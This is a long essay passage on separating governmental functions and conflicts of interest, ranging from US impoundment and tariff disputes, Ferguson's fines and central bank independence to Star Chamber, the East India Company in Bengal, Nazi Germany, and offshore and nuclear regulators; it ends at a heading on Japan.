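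The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected within four days. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concludes that under the Act the president may withhold money only temporarily, and may not let it expire unless Congress has cancelled it. GAO can sue to enforce the Act, but it depends on Congress for its budget. In 2025, Republicans in Congress advanced a bill that would cut GAO's funding by about $500 million and bar it from bringing these suits, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025).

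It is less clear whether the people who lose the money can sue. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that aid groups had no constitutional claim of their own. The dissenting judge, Florence Pan, called this holding "as startling as it is erroneous", as quoted in OPB's *President Trump can continue to withhold billions in foreign aid, court rules* (2025). The majority also said the 1974 Act barred suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. Two weeks later, the court deleted that statement in an order in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), so the opinion no longer bars such suits. In a separate case about cancelled aid, a judge has since let 15 claims proceed and dismissed three, as Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports.

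Delay in a dispute favours the side that holds the money. In 2025 the White House budget office paused a wide range of grants and loans, and a district judge blocked the pause. The office withdrew the memorandum ordering the pause, and the D.C. Circuit later lifted the block because there was nothing left to decide, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. That outcome does little to help a charity that has already dismissed its staff.

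Even a body with its own source of income can run out of money if someone else can stop the payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money every year. But the head of the bureau has to request the funds, and in 2025 its head stopped doing so. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reports that the policy, since suspended, almost closed the bureau. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported in September that three judges had ruled against the attempt to halt funding. Automatic payments would have been safer than payments on request.

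### Tariffs without a vote

The tariff dispute resembles the Stuarts' customs duties more closely. In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not give him that power. The vote was 6–3 (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts repeated Madison's remark that the legislature alone has access to the people's pockets.

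Trump replaced the tariffs that month with a 10% worldwide tariff under a different law. That law allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, and only Congress can extend them. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the specialist trade court ruled against these tariffs too and that the government appealed. ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reports that on 11 June an appeals court let the government keep collecting them for the time being and said the government was likely to win. The tariff was due to expire on 24 July.

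A court ruling against a tax does not by itself return the money. The trade court ordered refunds for every importer that had paid the illegal tariffs, but Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that the government is arguing on appeal that the court may not grant relief so widely. The importers have in effect made the government a forced loan, though unlike James I's lenders, they have a court that can order repayment.

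The 150-day limit on temporary tariffs is a better safeguard than the 45-day limit on withholding funds, because the tariffs end if Congress does nothing. In a pocket rescission, Congress's inaction lets the money expire unspent, as the president wanted.

### Enforcement that pays for itself

During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, a village in Ohio, tried Ed Tumey for possessing liquor. The mayor convicted him, fined him $100 and kept $12 in costs, which he would not have received for an acquittal. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. For Chief Justice Taft, it was enough that the arrangement might tempt an average man in the mayor's position not to hold the balance "nice, clear and true" between the state and the accused, whether or not this mayor had been biased.

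Taft also objected that the village kept half of each fine and that the mayor was responsible for the village's finances. This second stake is harder to remove, because paying a judge a fixed salary doesn't eliminate it if the judge's employer still needs the fines.

Ferguson, a Missouri city of about 21,000 people, increasingly relied on fines and fees for revenue. The Department of Justice investigated the city after the fatal shooting of Michael Brown in August 2014. Its *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) found that the city collected $1.38 million in fines and fees in the 2010 fiscal year, out of $11.07 million in general revenue. For 2015, the city budgeted $3.09 million out of $13.26 million. That would raise the share from 12% to 23%, with fines and fees accounting for 78% of the growth in revenue.

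The city planned for this. In March 2010 its finance director warned the police chief that revenue would be hard to raise "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly". The chief replied that he was considering shift schedules to put more officers on the street. A supervisor later reminded officers who wanted a detective's job that their activity totals would count. Between mid-2010 and mid-2014, annual citations rose by nearly half, while charges for assault, drunk driving and stealing stayed about the same. Officers also preferred city charges to equivalent state ones because the city kept the fines.

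Ferguson's court was part of the police department, so it was poorly placed to resist pressure to raise revenue. Its staff reported to the police chief, and its clerk could accept guilty pleas and collect fines. The chief did not hire the judge, but the city manager and council, who needed the revenue, decided every two years whether to reappoint the judge. In 2013 the court issued more than 9,000 arrest warrants, largely in cases that had begun with minor violations. One woman who parked illegally in 2007 received a $151 fine plus fees. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541.

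Money explains only part of what happened there. Black residents made up 67% of the population but received 90% of the citations, and the Department of Justice found that intentional discrimination was part of the reason. A city that gained nothing from fines could still discriminate, but the revenue gave officials a reason to protect the system even when they knew it was hurting people.

Ferguson's officials told the investigators that they were considering moving the court from the police department to the finance director's control. That would have separated the court from enforcement but joined it to the office that was asking for more tickets. Sending the fines to the state treasury would have been a better remedy, if the city could replace the income. However, a city that pays for enforcement and keeps none of the proceeds may enforce too little. The same conflict of interest can arise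 wherever an agency polices the people who supply its revenue, as when American officials both regulated offshore drilling and collected royalties from it.

### Keeping the printing press away from the government

A government that controls the currency can pay its bills by creating money. The resulting inflation works like a tax on everyone who holds cash, and no legislature has to vote for it. Many countries therefore give control of the money supply and interest rates to an independent central bank.

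Even a government that steals nothing may create too much inflation. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon gave a well-known model of this in 1983. In a simplified version, unexpected inflation briefly raises employment, so the government gains 4 units for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Inflation itself does harm, which grows faster as inflation rises. If π is actual inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, both in per cent, the government's payoff is

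4(π − πᵉ) − π²/2.

If everyone expects zero inflation, the government does best by choosing 4%. It gains 16 from extra employment and loses 8 from inflation, for a net gain of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%. The government still does best by choosing 4%, and because this surprises nobody, employment doesn't rise and the government loses 8. It would have done better with zero inflation, but nobody would have believed it if it had promised that. Handing the decision to a central banker who cares only about inflation makes the promise believable, for much the same reason that Parliament's control helped William III to borrow.

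Early evidence linking central bank independence to low inflation looked very strong. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have lower growth or higher unemployment.

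Data from sixteen countries can't show which way the causation runs between central bank independence and low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, can give a country both. On this view, making a central bank independent would achieve little in a country where nobody powerful wants low inflation. Germans also had reason to fear inflation after the hyperinflation of 1923.

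Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often central bank governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation. This fits the idea that independence matters when it exists in practice, which is why protection from dismissal has become so contentious at the Federal Reserve. But high inflation can itself lead to a governor's dismissal, so frequent dismissals may be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Independence probably helps a country that already wants stable prices to achieve them, but there is much less reason to think it can make a country want them.

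### Could distribution be a branch of its own?

A central bank handles only a small part of distribution, and it has a target that outsiders can measure. The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted to separate all public spending from rule-setting. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he proposed two elected assemblies. A Legislative Assembly would make only general rules. People would vote for it once in their lives, at 45, choosing members of their own age. Members would serve 15-year terms so that they would not need to please a party or seek re-election. A Governmental Assembly, elected much as parliaments are now, would direct the state's resources within those rules.

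The Legislative Assembly would decide how to share the tax burden among taxpayers, and the Governmental Assembly would decide how much to raise. A majority in the Governmental Assembly that wanted to spend 10% more would therefore have to raise its own supporters' taxes as well as everyone else's.

This limits who pays, but a majority can still spend the money on itself. Suppose that 100 equal towns each pay £1 million under a uniform tax, and representatives of 51 of them vote to spend all the money at home. Each of the 51 towns gets back £1.96 million and the other 49 get nothing. Hayek relied on a constitutional court to decide which powers each assembly had, but it is often hard to tell a general rule from a spending decision. For example, a subsidy open to every steelworks is general in form, even if the country has only one steelworks. Hayek's plan would also leave spending and enforcement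 together, as they were in Ferguson, because the Governmental Assembly would control the executive.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, divided the economic work itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), drawing on the economist Richard Musgrave, he described four branches of government:

- an allocation branch, which keeps markets competitive and uses taxes and subsidies to correct prices that leave out social costs;
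- a stabilisation branch, which aims at reasonably full employment;
- a transfer branch, which guarantees everyone a minimum income;
- a distribution branch, which taxes inheritance and gifts to prevent large concentrations of wealth, and raises the revenue that justice requires.

Rawls's branches are functions, and he said they do not match the usual organisation of government, so one finance ministry could perform all four. His scheme helps identify what a budget should achieve, but it gives no protection against a minister who controls all of it. Making the branches separate bodies would raise questions he did not try to answer. In a recession, the stabilisation branch might need to cut taxes just as the transfer branch needed more money for people who had lost their jobs. Someone would have to decide between them, and would therefore control the money.

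## What happened when one body held all the functions?

Officials in the small city of Ferguson ran its police, court and revenue collection together. Three governments combined similar functions on a much larger scale: Charles I's in England in the 1630s, the East India Company's in Bengal after 1765, and Hitler's in Germany from 1933. In the matters they cared about most, the same people made the rules, enforced them, took the money and judged anyone who objected. None of them had complete control, since ordinary courts still heard ordinary cases in England and Germany, and the nawab, Bengal's Indian ruler, kept nominal charge of criminal justice.

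| Function | England, 1629–1640 | Bengal, 1772 | Germany, August 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | The king and his Privy Council, by proclamation | The Company's governor and council in Calcutta | Hitler's cabinet |
| Enforcement | The Privy Council and the attorney general | The Company's revenue officers and army | Hitler's ministers, the police and the SS (Hitler's guards) |
| Distribution | The king and Privy Council, without Parliament's consent | The Company, which collected the land tax and spent it | Hitler's cabinet, including the budget and borrowing |
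| Dispute resolution | Star Chamber, where most of the judges were privy councillors | Company officials in civil and tax cases, Indian judges under Company supervision in criminal ones | A new court for treason, and Hitler himself when he chose |

### Charles I's councillors as judges

The court of Star Chamber was named after the room in Westminster where it met. It sat without juries, drew most of its judges from the royal council and could order any punishment short of death, according to Kesselring and Mears in *Star Chamber Matters*.

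After Charles dismissed Parliament in 1629, he could get no new statutes or taxes. His Privy Council, which ran the government from day to day, found substitutes for both. It issued proclamations forbidding things the law allowed, and the same councillors sat in Star Chamber to fine and imprison people who disobeyed. Edward Hyde, later Earl of Clarendon, was a lawyer who opposed these practices in Parliament before joining the king's side. In his history of the civil war (*Extracts from Clarendon’s History of the Rebellion*), he calls the two bodies "the same persons in several rooms" and complains that they had become courts of revenue as well as courts of law.

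Some of the rules reached far into private life. An order of April 1636, reproduced by British History Online, forbade anyone to wear imitation jewels. Another proclamation told gentlemen to leave London and return to their counties. According to Williams, in *Contemporary Knowledge of the Star Chamber and the Abolition of the Court*, Simonds D'Ewes believed that this proclamation did not apply to him, but decided to leave after Star Chamber imposed a "terrible censure" on someone who had stayed. He could not ask an independent judge what the proclamation meant, because the men who had issued it would decide his case.

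Clarendon writes that various "projects", many of them private monopolies, took £200,000 a year from the public, of which scarcely £1,500 reached King Charles. Ship money, a tax that the king levied without Parliament, supposedly to provide warships, brought him about £200,000 a year. When John Hampden refused to pay his 30 shillings, a majority of the ordinary judges upheld the tax. Clarendon thought this ruling angered people more than the tax had, because they had assumed that the law would protect them if they ever grew tired of paying.

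Religion did the court even more harm. In 1637 it tried William Prynne, Henry Burton and John Bastwick, who had published attacks on the bishops. By then three bishops regularly sat as judges. One of them, Archbishop Laud, spoke at length against the defendants but took no part in sentencing, because the case concerned him personally. The court had the defendants' ears cut off and sent them to prison for life. Williams finds that the bishops' role became the House of Commons' main complaint about Star Chamber, displacing earlier complaints about money.

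A war with the Scots finally forced Charles to call Parliament in 1640, and the next year Parliament abolished the court. The same statute (British History Online, *An Act for the Regulating the Privie Councell*) also barred the king and his council from deciding property disputes. It let anyone they imprisoned go to the ordinary judges, who had three court days to rule on whether the imprisonment was lawful. A judge who wilfully failed to do so owed the prisoner triple damages.

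Twentieth-century historians such as Geoffrey Elton and Thomas Barnes thought the court didn't deserve its reputation. It mostly heard private disputes over matters such as riot, fraud and libel, and plaintiffs valued its speed and flexibility. They filed 72 complaints in the first year of Elizabeth I's reign and about 732 in the last. Barnes found that the attorney general had begun only 600 of some 8,228 actions between 1603 and 1624, and he thought that just 52 of those 600 served the larger interests of the Crown.

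Kesselring and Mears object to the word "popular". Star Chamber's few hundred cases were a tiny share of the estimated 54,000 to 112,000 begun in all the central courts in 1606, and more than half of its plaintiffs under James I were gentry or nobility. Barnes's count also understates the Crown's part. The attorney general could begin a case orally, which left no written complaint, and in one large set of trial reports, 49 of his 73 cases have no matching document in the court's surviving files. His cases also nearly always reached a hearing, while most private ones did not.

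Both sides could be right about how the court behaved. A councillor with no interest in a fraud between two merchants may have judged it well, but the same man had a stake in the verdict when someone had defied his own proclamation. The number of private cases shows how rarely this conflict arose, but not how the court handled it.

### A trading company governs Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading company with its own army, which defeated the nawab of Bengal in 1757 and a larger alliance in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the land tax in Bengal and two neighbouring regions and to administer civil justice there. The nawab nominally kept control of the police and criminal courts, but he lived on an allowance from the Company, which also chose the deputy who did his work.

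The East India Company both governed Bengal and traded there. It set the tax and used the surplus to buy goods for export, so every rupee it spent on Bengal left less for buying those goods. From 1767 the British government, the only authority that could have restrained the Company, took £400,000 a year from it and so had a share in the proceeds.

A parliamentary committee later found that the Company's employees had accepted more than £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765. Robert Clive, who returned as governor in 1765, banned large presents, but he and his senior colleagues then formed a society with a monopoly of the trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco, and allotted themselves shares by rank. Clive argued that officials on low salaries would otherwise take bribes. But the men who regulated these markets now also owned the monopoly, and the directors in London took about three years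 to close the society.

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Yet the land tax, which raised 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69, still raised 14 million in the famine year and more than 15 million the year after. Hastings explained that officials had "violently kept up" the revenue, partly by charging survivors for neighbours who had died or fled. Anyone who objected had to complain to the people collecting the tax. If the population did fall by a third, the average survivor was paying half as much again as before.

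Historians disagree about how many people died. Hastings's estimate implies around ten million deaths, but Rajat Datta puts the number far lower. Historians also disagree about how much blame the Company deserves for a famine that began with a drought in a province that earlier rulers had also taxed heavily. The Company's position explains the tax better than the hunger, because nobody with power over the collectors gained by granting relief.

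The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked Parliament for a loan, which gave Parliament a chance to regulate it. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council of four over Bengal, banned officials from taking presents, and created a Supreme Court in Calcutta whose judges the Crown appointed. The new court soon disappointed people who had hoped it would be independent. In March 1775 an Indian official named Nandakumar accused Hastings, now governor-general, of taking 354,105 rupees in bribes. Within five months the court had tried Nandakumar for an old forgery and had him hanged. The chief justice, Elijah Impey, was a school friend of Hastings, and historians still argue about whether the two men colluded. In 1780 Hastings gave Impey a second, well-paid post as head of the Company's own civil courts, from which the Company could remove him at will. The House of Commons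 had Impey recalled.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers, to supervise how the Company governed, while the directors kept control of its trade and most appointments. This partly separated governing from trading in London, but the functions remained combined in the districts of Bengal.

### Taking the court away from the tax collector

Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, at first concentrated power further. In 1787 he made most district collectors judges and magistrates as well, partly to save money. He reversed this in the Cornwallis Code of 1793.

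In Bengal before 1793, a landholder who thought his tax demand was too high took the matter to a revenue court, where the judge was the collector who had made the demand. He could appeal to the Board of Revenue, which supervised the collector, and then to the governor-general and council, who spent the money. In the preamble to *The Bengal Land-Revenue Regulation, 1793* (Legitquest), Cornwallis's government pointed out that when the rules on assessing and collecting the tax were broken, "the revenue officers themselves must be the aggressors". People wronged by a collector could not expect him to put it right as a judge. Collectors also suspended their courts whenever judging got in the way of collecting. The government added that collectors' financial work made them unfit to judge between landlords and tenants, presumably because they needed the landlords' rents to come in.

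Cornwallis had an economic reason to care about this. The government had been revising the tax from year to year and usually claimed ten-elevenths of the rents after expenses, so landholders had little reason to improve their land. He fixed the tax permanently, but a collector who judged his own cases could still raise it by ruling that a landholder owed more. Separate courts made the promise of a fixed tax believable, just as Parliament's control of taxes had made William III's promise to repay his loans believable.

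The Cornwallis Code abolished the revenue courts and moved their cases to the ordinary civil courts. According to Banglapedia's *Cornwallis Code*, each district now had its own judge, who also took over the collector's powers as magistrate. Landholders could sue a collector for what he did in office, and collectors could no longer trade.

The separation was far from complete. The governor-general and council still made the regulations, directed revenue collection and, until 1801, sat as the highest court of appeal. Each district judge also ran the police, so the Code had separated judging from tax collection but combined it with enforcement. Tenants gained much less than landlords. The new courts soon had huge backlogs, and in 1799 the government strengthened landlords' powers to seize the property of tenants who fell behind on rent.

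In 1831 the government began giving the magistrate's work back to the collectors. It separated the two offices again in Bengal in 1837 and reunited them in 1859, after the rebellion of 1857. Officials argued that combining the offices saved money and put one person clearly in charge of each district. Civil suits stayed with the judges, so a landholder could still dispute his tax before someone other than the collector, but a villager who had angered the collector could be tried by him or one of his subordinates. Indian nationalists campaigned against the combined office from the 1880s, and India's constitution of 1950 directs the state to separate the judiciary from the executive.

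### Germany in 1933 and 1934

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 at the head of a coalition. A month later, after a fire at the Reichstag (the German parliament), President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties and let the police hold people without trial. The Enabling Act followed in March and needed a two-thirds majority because it changed the constitution. The Nazis kept out all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats, and stationed SA and SS men in the chamber to frighten the others (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *The Enabling Act*). Hitler won over the Catholic Centre Party with promises (German History in Documents and Images, *Enabling Act Adopted*, 1933).

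The law passed by 444 votes to 94. If the 107 missing deputies had all attended and voted against it, it would still have passed with 69%. The arrests therefore mattered more for their effect on the deputies who were still free than for the votes they removed.

The Act let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution and laws on the budget and government borrowing. It set clear limits, but nobody outside the government was willing to enforce them. The cabinet could not alter the Reichstag, the president's powers, or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states, and the Act would lapse in 1937. By August 1934 the cabinet had abolished the Reichsrat and merged the presidency with Hitler's own office, and in 1937 a Nazi-dominated Reichstag renewed the Act.

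In April 1933 the cabinet passed a law to dismiss Jewish and politically unreliable officials, including judges. A year later it created the People's Court to try treason cases. Under the *Law Amending Criminal Law and Criminal Procedure* (1934), nobody could appeal the court's decisions, and its president could reject the defendant's choice of lawyer.

Even this court played no part in the purge of June 1934. Vagts (2012), in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency*, writes that Hitler probably believed he was in danger, but that no evidence of a plot ever appeared. Hitler admitted to 77 deaths, and later research suggests two or three times as many. The government that had ordered the killings also judged them, when its cabinet declared on 3 July that they were lawful as self-defence by the state.

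Schmitt thought this conceded too much. In the article Vagts translates, Schmitt objects to treating the purge as an emergency measure that needed forgiveness afterwards, since that would imply that Hitler had stepped outside the law. He calls the purge "true judging", subject to no law. He says that any killings Hitler had not authorised were serious crimes, but that the courts could not decide which ones these were in doubtful cases, which left the decision to Hitler alone. According to Vagts, the squads killed some people by mistake because their names resembled those of the intended victims. Even a short hearing should have caught these mistakes.

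Carl Schmitt wrote in 1933 that no important area of public life could be independent of the leader. Historians such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen doubt that Hitler's government was ever so unified, and describe ministries, party offices and the SS fighting over the same responsibilities. Other historians put more weight on Hitler's own decisions. In either case, the rivalry did little for the victims, because someone persecuted by one agency could not get protection from another. Several agencies held power, but there was no separation of powers until Germany lost the war.

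### Did the concentration cause the abuse?

In Germany, the Nazis were already strong enough to lock up deputies before the Enabling Act let them make laws, so a better-written constitution would probably not have stopped them in March 1933. The Act still helped them, because without it Hitler would have needed Hindenburg's signature for every emergency decree and would have found it harder to present his actions as legal. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that German judges regarded the government as legitimate and continued to serve it. Some of them might have balked at an open coup.

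England is harder to judge. Elizabeth I's councillors had also sat in Star Chamber, and Clarendon thought their records showed acts as high-handed as any under Charles, though they followed short, constant rules and caused less resentment. So the overlap between council and court cannot by itself explain why the 1630s went badly. The change was that Charles needed money and would not call Parliament, and the overlap gave him a way to raise money without it. Coke and other judges had advised in 1610 that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation, so the ordinary courts might well have refused to punish people for breaking proclamations. The ship money case suggests that they would not have resisted the king on everything, since he could also dismiss judges.

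The Parliament that abolished Star Chamber also combined these powers. Two months before the abolition, it had used an act of attainder to execute the Earl of Strafford, the king's leading minister, after his impeachment trial ran into trouble. During the civil war, its committees raised taxes, decided who counted as a royalist and seized royalists' estates. Some of the writers who first argued for separating powers in these years were as concerned about Parliament as about the king.

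In Bengal, too, conquest and most of the presents came before the grant of 1765, and the Company could take what it liked because it had an army. The collectors' courts are better evidence about the effects of combining functions, because the same government joined the offices of collector and judge in 1787 and separated them in 1793 without any change in who held power. But the Code also fixed the tax permanently on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of what followed was due to the courts. Cornwallis's government also did not count the collectors' wrongful judgments. It argued from their incentives, as Coke had done about the College of Physicians, and its remedy depended on governors in Calcutta who were willing to lose cases in courts they had set up themselves.

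## What happened when bodies policed matters in which they had a stake?

Few modern institutions hold as much power as the East India Company did in Bengal. Much more commonly, a body has a second job that conflicts with its duty to check something. A regulator may collect money from the companies it inspects, or a trader may keep the records of his own trades. Several such bodies have failed badly enough to prompt official inquiries. In most of these cases somebody then divided the jobs, so we can ask whether that helped.

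### Offshore drilling in the United States

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced and enforced safety rules on their rigs. It took in an average of $13.7 billion a year from offshore and onshore leases, according to its mission statement (quoted in Middlebury College, 2010). Time reported that only the tax service brought in more money for the government.

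On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Millions of barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which found in January 2011 that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put production ahead of safety.

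MMS did try to tighten its rules. Under several administrations it proposed requiring companies to manage their rigs under a documented safety plan, but the industry objected, and the rule was not issued until September 2010. MMS also proposed that companies report more data about accidents, but the proposal failed when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. A safety agency that collected no royalties would have met the same opposition.

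The department's inspector general had already found misconduct at MMS. Between 2002 and 2006, nearly a third of the staff of a programme that accepted royalties in oil instead of cash took gifts from oil companies, according to a memo quoted by the Center for Effective Government. Devaney (2008) told Congress in *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* that these employees had "a callous disregard for the rules", but that most of the programme's staff had taken no part.

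Kendall (2010), in *Investigative Report*, describes an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where safety inspectors also commonly accepted gifts, including meals, sports tickets and places in shooting contests, until MMS dismissed a supervisor for similar conduct in 2007. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times in 2008 while negotiating a job with it. Another told an oil company employee by email that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". Many of the inspectors and the people they inspected had known one another since childhood. Kendall worried most about how easily they moved between government and industry.

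These friendships had nothing to do with royalties, so moving royalty collection to another office would not have changed them. The job offers are also difficult to police. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company may prefer them to bribes. It has to keep a bribe secret, so a new inspector cannot tell whether it kept its promise to the last one, but everyone can see whom it hires. If it regularly hires lenient inspectors, their successors learn that leniency can get them a job without anyone having to make an illegal offer.

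De Chiara and Schwarz propose barring inspectors from joining the company only if they reported nothing against it. This removes the reward for silence while still letting an agency recruit people who hope for a career in the industry. But it also punishes an honest inspector who found nothing because the platform was safe. MMS chose a simpler rule and promised a two-year waiting period.

The agency's lack of resources may have mattered as much as its conflict of interest. The commission found that its budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation had shrunk or stayed flat for twenty years while deepwater production boomed, and that it lacked engineers who understood the new technology. Congress showed little interest in the problem. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counts 22 hearings between 1982 and 1995 that had MMS witnesses and dealt substantially with regulation, but only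 one between 1996 and 2009, which was mainly about drilling on land.

From 2004 to 2009, according to Weaver, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Weaver adds that the commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely reason. Britain had taken offshore safety away from its energy ministry after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But it also began to require the operator of each installation to show, in a "safety case", how it would control the risks. Because Britain made the two reforms together, we cannot tell from the lower death rate how much the separation contributed.

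### Three bodies, then two

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that MMS be split up. By October 2011, three bodies had replaced it. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected the rigs.

The commission wanted a more independent safety body, with a director appointed for five or six years and funding from industry fees. Its co-chairs complained that every division still reported to the same senior official under Salazar's first arrangement, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

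Carrigan considers the split largely symbolic. The revenue staff had always worked separately, in Colorado, while the offshore staff were in Louisiana. After the split, leasing and safety staff kept the same New Orleans offices and computer system, and one official told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they could still "walk down the hall" to see one another. Carrigan also notes that the government created MMS in 1982 because the previous arrangement collected too little of what companies owed. Before the spill, Congress was considering how to combine more of these functions.

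Five years after the split, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. BSEE had also put its field environmental staff back under regional managers, which undid a reform meant to protect them from pressure to favour production. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government programmes. GAO removed it after BSEE had worked through more than 180 reforms, according to Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List*.

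BSEE remained reluctant to punish companies. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024) found that BSEE rarely fined companies that missed deadlines for plugging old wells and removing old platforms. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2024) reported that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue.

The split had one clear benefit. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said a separate bureau gave a safety official a place in the department's regular leadership meetings (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Before that, safety came up mainly after an accident.

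On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that failures by companies, not the structure of MMS, were the main root causes of the disaster.

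The commission's findings only partly support that argument. The commission listed nine decisions that made the blowout more likely, all of them made by BP and its contractors. MMS could still share the blame, because a safety regulator is supposed to catch companies' mistakes. It had approved one of the nine decisions, the plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, and the commission thought the agency's mixed duties had weakened its oversight.

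The loss of staff may do more harm than the merger. Northey and Stevenson report that the two bureaus once had 1,500 full-time employees and now have about 1,000, and that the administration wants to cut this to 874. Meanwhile, the law requires more lease sales, and the new agency will also regulate seabed mining. The administration put the head of the Alaska safety office on leave after he wrote in a public comment that cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels". Cruickshank thinks a merged agency can still make safety a priority if its managers want to. Two days before the merger, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026) published a letter in which four Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine the plan.

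### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made US nuclear weapons, to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. To separate these jobs, the AEC gave its regulatory staff their own director in 1961, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both, and the officials who developed reactors controlled the money for safety research.

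The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a stake in the nuclear industry it regulated, and this mattered in the late 1960s, when companies began to order much larger reactors. The regulatory staff wanted to know whether emergency cooling systems would work if a large reactor lost its water. Milton Shaw, the head of reactor development, thought research on existing designs was nearly complete and gave priority to a new type, the breeder reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about emergency cooling. Their testimony embarrassed the agency, which had been telling the public the systems were adequate.

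Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over research and development. Safety was one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government also wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Nobody at the NRC made sure that operators at other plants learned from this, and those at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake.

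American reactors have had no comparable accident since Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deserves some of the credit, because it improved operator training and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. The companies that ran the reactors also had a strong reason to check one another, since another accident anywhere could have closed all their reactors. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do this.

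The NRC's independence is now in dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The 1974 law lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said his dismissal was unlawful. The White House argued that an agency works better when its leaders share the same goals.

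Trump's order pointed out that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High building costs and cheap gas explain much of this, but critics of the NRC also have a serious argument that a regulator held responsible only for accidents has little reason to consider the harm of not building reactors, such as deaths from pollution when a country burns coal instead. However, a commissioner who fears dismissal may approve a dangerous reactor as readily as a safe one.

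Another order that month directed the Energy Department to speed up approval of test reactors, including private companies' designs, under its own authority instead of the NRC's. This revives part of the AEC's conflict of interest, because the department that wants the reactors built also decides whether they are safe. The argument for the plan is that test reactors are small and engineers need experience with new designs.

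### Nuclear power in Japan

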